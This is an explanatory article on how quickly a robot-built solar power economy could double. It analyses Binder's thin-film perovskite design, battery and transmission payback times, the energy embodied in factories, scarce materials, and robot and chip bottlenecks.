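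The harder part is substitution. Lemoine cites a study that put the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs at about 0.42 in mining, though he calls the estimate noisy. A value below one seems likely for panel factories too, because extra electricity can't lift a sheet of glass onto a frame without a machine. Energy could therefore hardly replace the other inputs across the whole supply chain.

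Adding robots to the model removes the need for easy substitution. In this second version, robots and energy make both panels and more robots. If the economy doubles its robots and its panels, it can make twice as many of each, so the two can grow together indefinitely even with an elasticity of substitution of one. Neither can outgrow the other for long, because production needs both robots and energy. Growth lasts only if the panels are productive enough, and the required productivity is lower if robots are easier to make or last longer.

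Economists had already found a similar condition for robots. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray showed in 2017 that automation can sustain growth if each additional robot makes sufficiently more than one new robot. Lemoine points out that such models generally ignore the energy robots need, and that a scarce energy supply would tend to stop the growth. In his model the panels keep up with the robots, as they do in Binder's solar economy.

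Lemoine's definition of EROI differs from those used for fossil fuels, and it does limit doubling time. It compares the energy invested at a given moment with the increase in yearly output that follows, so it equals one plus the yearly return on that energy. The growth rate of energy supply is then

g = s × (EROI − 1)

where s is the reinvested share. Since s cannot exceed one, an economy with an EROI of 1.05 on this definition can't increase its energy supply by more than about 5% a year, and needs at least 14 years to double it. That explains how growth can continue in Lemoine's simulation while EROI falls almost to one. A panel with a one-year payback and a lifetime EROI of 25 has an EROI of just under 2 by this measure.

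Even when panels multiply quickly in this model, the rest of the economy grows much more slowly, because robots make panels and other robots but human workers still help to make everything else. Output per person grows at a fraction αE/(αE + αL) of the rate at which energy per person grows, where αE and αL are the shares of energy and labour in production. With 5% for energy and 60% for labour, the fraction is one-thirteenth, so if energy per person doubled every year, output per person would double every 13 years. In Lemoine's simulation of growth without robots, the number of panels grows explosively while output per person rises by 0.2% to 0.3% a year.

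If robots did all the work, labour's share would be zero and the fraction would be one, so output would grow as fast as the energy supply. Binder assumes this, which explains much of the difference between his results and Lemoine's. Both find that solar power can supply the energy for its own growth once machines make the panels. They disagree about what else machines can make, and energy payback times can't resolve that disagreement.

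## How short the payback time of a solar system could become

A solar-powered base can double faster if its panels take less energy to make. Today's panels take a lot because they have to survive outdoors for decades, but a base that doubled every few months would gain little from panels that last 25 years. In the fourth part of his series, Binder estimates how little energy a solar power system could take to make if engineers designed it only to be copied quickly. He allows for decades of engineering progress and plenty of robot labour, but leaves out speculative technology such as machines that assemble products atom by atom.

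### The least mass and the least energy per kilogram

The energy needed to make a product is roughly its mass multiplied by the energy needed per kilogram, and physics sets a minimum for both. A solar cell must be thick enough to absorb light, and a cable must be thick enough to carry its current without overheating. A battery stores energy in chemical bonds, so it needs enough atoms to hold that energy.

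Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy needed to make a kilogram of metal. The Gibbs free energy of a reaction is the least work that can drive it. Separating aluminium from its oxide takes at least 29 megajoules (MJ), or about 8 kWh, per kilogram of metal. For iron the minimum is 6.6 MJ. No future process can use less unless it starts from scrap.

Current production of both metals is already fairly close to these minimums. Binder's design uses 76 MJ per kilogram of aluminium, 2.6 times the minimum, and 13 MJ per kilogram of steel, twice the minimum. He cites a 2008 survey by Worrell and colleagues in which the world's best plants were within a factor of about two of the minimum for both metals, and says that the ratios have barely changed in decades. The gap looks larger in engineering databases because their figures include the fuel burned to generate electricity.

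Some other materials take much more energy to produce than the theoretical minimum. Copper often comes from sulphide ores, for which that minimum is below zero because burning off the sulphur releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Producing copper still takes a lot of energy, because miners have to crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Titanium also takes far more energy than its minimum, but every attempt to replace the usual process has failed.

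Getting closer to the floor usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages that recover waste heat. A process reaches the floor only if it runs infinitely slowly, which is no use to a growing base. Reducing mass can save far more energy, because the energy needed per kilogram varies by only about a factor of ten across most materials, while the thickness of a layer can vary by a factor of thousands.

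### A plastic film that lasts one year

Binder's panel is a thin plastic sheet, similar to the film farmers spread over fields, that a machine unrolls on the ground and fastens with steel staples. It has two light-absorbing layers, the upper one for visible light and the lower one for the infrared light that passes through. Both are made of perovskites, crystals that absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick captures about 99% of the light it can use. A silicon wafer is 130 micrometres thick.

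| Per square metre of panel | Mass (g) | Energy with today's processes (MJ) | Energy at the thermodynamic floor (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic sheets and filling | 67.8 | 1.90 | 1.17 |
| Moisture barriers (aluminium oxide) | 6.0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Two perovskite layers | 4.8 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Electrical contacts, hard coating and other thin layers | 9.9 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Steel staples | 11.0 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
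| Shaping and bonding the film | – | 0.32 | 0 |
| Total | 99.5 | 4.08 | 1.24 |

A current silicon panel weighs about 12 kg per square metre, over a hundred times as much as the film. Making the panel with its inverter, mounting and cables takes about 860 MJ per square metre, based on the earlier table of inputs. Making the film takes about 4 MJ per square metre, or 6 MJ with its cables and converter.

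Binder's energy figure for plastic is probably a little too low for a base without fossil fuels. He uses 28 MJ per kilogram, while the earlier estimate for today's panels used 20 kWh, or 72 MJ. The difference seems to be the energy contained in the oil the plastic is made from, which he does not count. At 72 MJ per kilogram, the film would take about 7 MJ per square metre instead of 4, which would add little more than a day to the payback time of the full system.

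At a sunny site, an average of 200 watts of sunlight falls on each square metre, counting nights. Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of it into electricity and loses a fifth of that to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves an average of 40 watts. The theoretical limit for two layers is about 46%, so better two-layer cells would produce less than twice as much.

### Converters, lines and batteries

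Each hectare of film feeds a converter that raises the voltage from 1,500 volts to a level suited to long-distance transmission. The cables and converter take about 1.9 MJ per square metre of film, nearly half as much as the film itself. Converters increasingly use silicon carbide switches, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a fleet that doubles in weeks, so the design uses silicon switches, which need a magnetic core about 2.7 times heavier.

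The transmission line uses bare aluminium wire on steel towers and runs at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. High voltage saves metal because the amount of wire needed for a given loss falls with the square of the voltage, but it also requires taller towers. Building the line takes about 16 grams of material and 0.44 MJ of energy for each kilowatt carried one kilometre. At 1,000 km, the line accounts for more than half of the energy needed to build the whole system.

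A battery normally takes much more energy to make than it can hold, because the bonds that store the energy also determine how much energy it takes to produce the material. Binder avoids much of this energy use by using iron ore, which takes almost no energy to obtain. Charging an iron-air battery turns the ore into metallic iron, which rusts as the battery discharges. A battery that delivers 1 MJ per charge takes 3.8 MJ to make, including 1.4 MJ for the first charge, part of which is never recovered. Lithium batteries need roughly ten times as much material for the same storage.

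Iron-air batteries also return only about 55% of the electricity put into them. Because the film takes so little energy to make, making more of it to cover the losses takes less energy than building more efficient batteries. With today's panels, it would take more.

The design stores about 12 hours of average output, which covers a night but not a run of cloudy days. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumed four hours, and Binder agreed with a commenter who objected that this was nowhere near enough for reliable solar power. Increasing storage from 12 hours to two days would lengthen the payback time of the 1,000 km system from about 10 days to 16.

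### Payback times of days

Making the film, cables and converter takes 0.15 MJ per watt of average power delivered. A watt delivers 0.0864 MJ a day, so a system with no storage or transmission line has an energy payback time of 1.7 days. Overnight storage and 1,000 km of line raise the total to 0.90 MJ per watt, or about 10 days. If making every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy, that payback time would fall to a little over 3 days.

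| System | Payback, today's processes (days) | Payback, thermodynamic floor (days) | Shortest doubling time, energy in the system only (days) | With the energy in factories (days) | With delays as well (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line, no storage | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| No line, storage | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
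| 1,000 km line, storage | 10.4 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

When solar power is transmitted over long distances, storage shortens the payback time because a line that runs day and night needs less metal. Without storage, the line carries nothing at night and peaks at noon, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same losses. Systems with and without storage have equal payback times at a distance somewhere between 500 and 1,000 km.

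Binder thinks even advanced nanotechnology would face the same overhead for storing and moving power, so it would still take weeks to double. If it could use power where it was generated, panel thickness would limit how fast it doubled, and he says he can't rule out doubling times of several days.

These figures depend on materials moving through the supply chain in days. Binder estimates that the average unit of energy goes into the 1,000 km system 2.4 days before the system starts working. With a payback of 10.4 days, the delay formula gives a maximum growth rate of 29 a year, down from 35 without the delay. Most of this delay is unavoidable, because a field finished at sunset cannot produce power until morning. Refining copper and nickel takes a week, but those metals account for only about 4% of the energy.

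Real supply chains are much slower. If the half-year delay assumed earlier for silicon panels also applied to this system, it would take about two months to double, despite its ten-day payback time. Binder tests shorter delays of up to twelve days for transport and waiting at each link of the chain. The doubling time then stays between about ten days and a month for all four designs.

### The energy in the factories

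Smelters and cable works also take energy to build. In a slow-growing economy this energy hardly matters, because it is spread over decades of each factory's output. It matters more in a fast-growing economy, where most factories are new and have produced little so far.

An aluminium smelting cell shows how large the effect is. Binder's cell took about 2.6 terajoules to build, mostly for carbon blocks and steel. It makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 terajoules, so about 16 days of production use as much energy as building the cell. Over a ten-year life, building the cell would add about 0.4% to the energy in each kilogram of aluminium. But a base that grows by 5.4% a day has to add 5.4% more cells every day. Because each cell takes about 16 days' worth of smelting energy to build, this adds more than 80% to the energy in the aluminium.

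Binder repeats this calculation for 36 processes. In the 1,000 km system with storage, the energy used directly comes to 10.4 days of output. The factories add 154 × g days, where g is the growth rate per day, because a base that grows faster must build more factories relative to what it produces. Replacing the payback time T in g × T = 1 with this sum gives

10.4 g + 154 g² = 1

The solution is g = 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year, so the base doubles in 13 days. At that rate the payback time is 18.7 days, of which factories account for 8.3. Aluminium smelting makes up 46 of the 154, the workshops that make transmission towers 29 and the plants that make silicon switches 17. Binder also allows for the time needed to build each factory, usually two to three weeks. Together with the supply chain delays, this raises the doubling time to 16 days.

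The factories reduce the gains from saving energy in the system itself. Halving the energy of every step, with the same factories per unit of energy, would shorten the doubling time from 13 days to about 8. The version with no line and no storage has a payback time of 1.7 days, which alone would allow a doubling time of just over a day, but the factories raise it to nearly a week.

Binder also recalculates the limit using the factories of 2017. He values the system's materials at that year's prices and enters them in the American input-output tables. In this calculation, the base doubles in 32 days. The doubling time increases partly because the factories are heavier and partly because the tables include suppliers that a stripped-down base might not need.

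### Whether the film would survive

A film laid on the ground has to withstand rain, wind, hail, heat and mud for a year. Perovskites are sensitive to moisture, so the design depends on a one-micrometre layer of aluminium oxide on each face.

Field results so far are mixed. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested two perovskite modules outdoors in northern Italy from June 2024 to June 2025 (pv magazine, *One-year perovskite solar module testing shows promising outdoor stability*, 2026). One module's efficiency peaked above 15% in summer 2024 and was 12% to 13% in May 2025, by which time the other's had fallen below 7%. In another one-year outdoor test, the Dutch institute TNO and Fraunhofer ISE also found significant degradation in one-centimetre-square cells that combined two perovskite layers with silicon (pv magazine, *One-year outdoor testing reveals degradation paths in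 perovskite tandem solar cells*, 2026).

Laboratory results are better. *Researchers achieve record perovskite solar module stability* (pv magazine, 2026) describes a 48-square-centimetre module that kept about 95% of its efficiency after 5,000 hours under bright light. A sunny site takes nearly three years to receive that much light, so light alone probably wouldn't ruin the film within a year. Moisture and daily heating and cooling are harder to reproduce indoors.

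A loss of output over a year matters less for growth than these tests suggest. In a fleet that doubles every 16 days, the average panel is only 23 days old. If every panel failed after three months, the fleet would lose about 2% of its panels and its growth would barely slow. The film therefore has to last two or three months, and lasting a full year matters mainly once growth slows.

Lower efficiency would lengthen the payback time only a little, because the film accounts for a small part of the energy needed to make the system. At half the assumed efficiency, about what the better Italian module had left, the 1,000 km system would take about 12 days to repay its energy instead of 10. The assumed 25% is slightly optimistic. The Chinese company UtmoLight and the University of New South Wales reached 19.6% with a full-size module, according to pv magazine's *UtmoLight, UNSW achieve 19.6% efficiency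 for 2.81 m² perovskite solar module* (2026). pv magazine's *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficieny for meter scale perovskite solar modules* (2026) reports 24.0% for a module of 810 square centimetres.

The larger risk is that plastic can't protect the cells. Both Italian modules had glass on the front and back, so neither was a test of anything like the film. If the design needed as much glass as a current silicon panel, about 10 kg per square metre, making the glass alone would take about 105 MJ per square metre. The payback time of the 1,000 km system would rise from 10 days to about eight weeks, and its shortest doubling time would rise to nearly six weeks, even without counting the factories.

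Binder's energy figure for the moisture barrier is another weak point, because it assumes faster coating methods than the one makers of flexible electronics use today, which grows the layer almost one sheet of atoms at a time. But even if the barrier took ten times as much energy, the payback time would rise only to 15 days.

The battery depends on a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon, which helps the cell take in oxygen from the air. Researchers have demonstrated the catalyst's durability only over hundreds of hours, and Binder calls this durability his biggest open assumption about the battery. If the catalyst failed, the base could use a simpler one that lowers the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, and make up the loss with roughly 6% more film. A catalyst failure would therefore do far less damage than a film failure.

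### Life-cycle assessments of real perovskite panels

Published assessments of perovskite panels give much longer payback times than Binder's 1.2 days, which covers only the film. In 2020, Xueyu Tian, Samuel Stranks and Fengqi You estimated 0.35 years (128 days) for a panel with two perovskite layers, compared with 1.52 years for their silicon benchmark. A 2015 assessment estimated two to three months for panels with a single perovskite layer.

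The gap between them is about a hundredfold, and lighter materials don't seem to explain it. Tian and colleagues also considered a flexible, lightweight version of their panel, but it shortened the payback time by only about 6%, which suggests that most of the energy used to make the original panel did not go into heavy glass. Factories that make thin layers also use energy to run vacuum pumps, heat and recover solvents, clean the air and make products that fail inspection. Binder allows for these uses by multiplying the minimum energy thermodynamics requires for each deposited layer by a factor typical of mature processes. In Binder's estimate, shaping and bonding the film adds only 8% to the total.

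A growing industry would surely cut the energy needed a good deal, since thin-film processes have become far more efficient before and the factories behind the 2020 estimate did not yet exist at scale. But nobody has made a square metre of working solar panel of any kind for 4 MJ, and Binder's figure is what he expects after long development. If the film took as much energy as the lightweight panel of Tian and colleagues, the 1,000 km system would have an energy payback time of roughly half a year. That is still shorter than for today's silicon panels with batteries and lines, but most of the improvement over them would be lost.

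The case for a payback of about ten days depends mostly on whether manufacturing energy can come close to the energy in the materials. Binder argues that the estimate is robust because the energy is spread across many materials and components, so an error in one of them would have little effect on the total. This holds if the errors are independent, but not if the whole method underestimates what factories use, because then the estimate for every component would be too low.

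### Plant designs from an AI model

Binder developed the solar system with help from Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model made by Anthropic. A later version, Opus 4.8, sized the lightest plant that could perform each process for a year, and Claude also estimated how long each plant would take to build. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* warns that an AI wrote much of its appendices and that they are less polished than the main text. The plants in the fourth part are rough designs with plausible lists of materials, and no engineer has built one.

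Binder compares the plants with today's industries by calculating how many days of production use as much energy as is embodied in the plant. For aluminium, this is 16 days in the design and 38 in the 2017 statistics. For semiconductors, it is 151 days in the design and 235 in the statistics. Of the ten largest items, only the catalyst works and the machines that install the system in the field are heavier than their present-day counterparts.

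Transport is the outlier, at 38 days in the design and 732 in the statistics. Binder attributes the gap to his trucks running around the clock, which is reasonable for driverless trucks but probably doesn't account for a factor of 19. Using the present-day figure for trucks would raise the doubling time before delays from 13 days to nearly 16, and using present-day figures for all ten items would raise it to about 18. The plant designs could therefore be wrong by a large factor without adding more than a week or so to the doubling time.

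The construction times seem more doubtful. In the first part, Binder describes six months as current best practice for a large factory and cites Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days. If every plant in the chain took 168 days to build instead of two to three weeks, the base would double in about 32 days rather than 16. Robots that work all night would presumably build faster than Tesla did, but a five-week limit for an aluminium smelter is ambitious because the furnace lining alone has to warm up slowly for one to two weeks to avoid cracking.

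Factories could also be both heavier and slower to build. If the 32 days that Binder finds with today's factories reflect extra equipment alone, and those factories also take 168 days to build, the base would double in roughly eight weeks. All of these tests start from the same list of materials, so they would not reveal a mistake in its entries for the film or the battery.

### Caesium, iodine and other scarce materials

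With a short payback time, a fleet can grow until it runs out of materials. Binder compares the materials his system needs with known reserves, the deposits that miners could work profitably today. Delivering 18 terawatts (TW), about as much power as the world now uses in all forms, would take 60,000 tonnes of caesium and 1.6 million tonnes of iodine for the perovskite layers. Reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes of caesium and 6.3 million tonnes of iodine.

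By these figures, caesium would run out at about 60 TW and iodine at about 70 TW. A fleet that doubled every 16 days would go from 18 TW to 60 TW in less than a month. Tin would run short at about 500 TW, and nickel at a similar level. Copper reserves would last until about 1,100 TW, and covering all the world's land with solar panels would yield about 6,000 TW.

Reserves also overstate the usable supply, because the base has to mine the material in time. The world mines a little over 30,000 tonnes of iodine a year, and at that rate the iodine for the first 18 TW would take about 50 years to mine. The energy calculation includes the energy used in mining, but it assumes that the ore is there and that a mine can open in weeks. Recycling would help little during growth, because the panels that retire after a year come from a fleet more than 20 doublings smaller. It would help a great deal once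 growth stopped, when the whole fleet would need replacing every year.

Seawater contains plenty of iodine, but only at about 0.06 grams per tonne. Lifting the water ten metres would take about 1.6 gigajoules per kilogram of iodine, even if extraction recovered all of it. This would add nearly two days to the ten-day payback, which the base could tolerate. Caesium is harder to replace, but Binder notes that the design needs it only in the perovskite layers and that versions without it should be possible. Researchers would have to show that such versions last, since caesium makes perovskites more stable.

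The supply of silver and gold does not limit the power system, because its contacts are carbon and zinc oxide and its wiring is copper and aluminium. Silver and gold could still matter for the electronics in robots and computers. One commenter on the first part feared that they would cost more than the entire economy if they had to come from ordinary rock.

### Robots and chips

Binder treats robots as abundant. He counts a fleet of installation machines and the electricity the robots use during installation, at 1 kW each, but not the long supply chain behind the robots and the computers that control them. His assumed installation time is less than one robot-hour per kilowatt of delivered power.

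Today's industry needs far more labour than that. The earlier estimate of 36 hours per rated kilowatt, including work in mines and factories, equals about 240 hours per delivered kilowatt, because a panel delivers only about 15% of its rating on average. Suppose the new system needed a tenth of this, or 24 hours, and each robot and its computers took 10,000 kWh to make and 1.5 kW to run, as assumed earlier. Running the robots would add 1.5 days to the payback time. Making them would add much more, because robots are young capital like the factories, and would raise the 154 in the equation to about 570. The doubling time before delays would rise from 13 days to 21. With the full 240 hours, it would be about eight weeks.

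The computers could use more than that. In the first part of the series, Binder assumes that a server with eight AI chips, which draws 12 kW, can do the thinking of 30 people, or 0.4 kW per person. This rests on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If a robot needed a hundred times the central estimate, the electricity its computers used over 24 robot-hours per kilowatt would alone add 40 days to the payback time.

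Production of advanced chips might also be slow to scale up for reasons unrelated to energy. In the comments on the first part, one reader suggested separating the most advanced chips, which need extremely complex lithography machines, from simpler ones that factories could scale up quickly. The switches in Binder's converters are simpler chips, while capable AI runs on advanced processors. Binder accepts that vehicles, robots and chips could hold growth back more than energy would, and says they are harder to analyse from first principles.

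If the rest of the economy still used today's methods, a power system with a ten-day payback would be far better than necessary. Even with free energy, such an economy would take about five and a half months to double in Binder's model. At that pace, a base would use only about 5% of its power output to expand and replace the minimal system. If the payback time were ten times longer, the share would be about 55%, and energy would slow growth again. The exact number of days therefore matters little until other industries can also double in weeks. Binder argues in his August article that the AIs of an automated economy would transform production within a few doublings.

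Outside reviewers have not examined the design in much detail. Grilo questions how likely an industrial explosion is, which bears on the whole project, but doesn't dispute any of the engineering. The comments on the first part deal mostly with chips, storage and raw materials. An engineer who had run a thin-film factory could probably say within a day whether 4 MJ per square metre is plausible, and that review would be more useful than further calculations of the growth rate.
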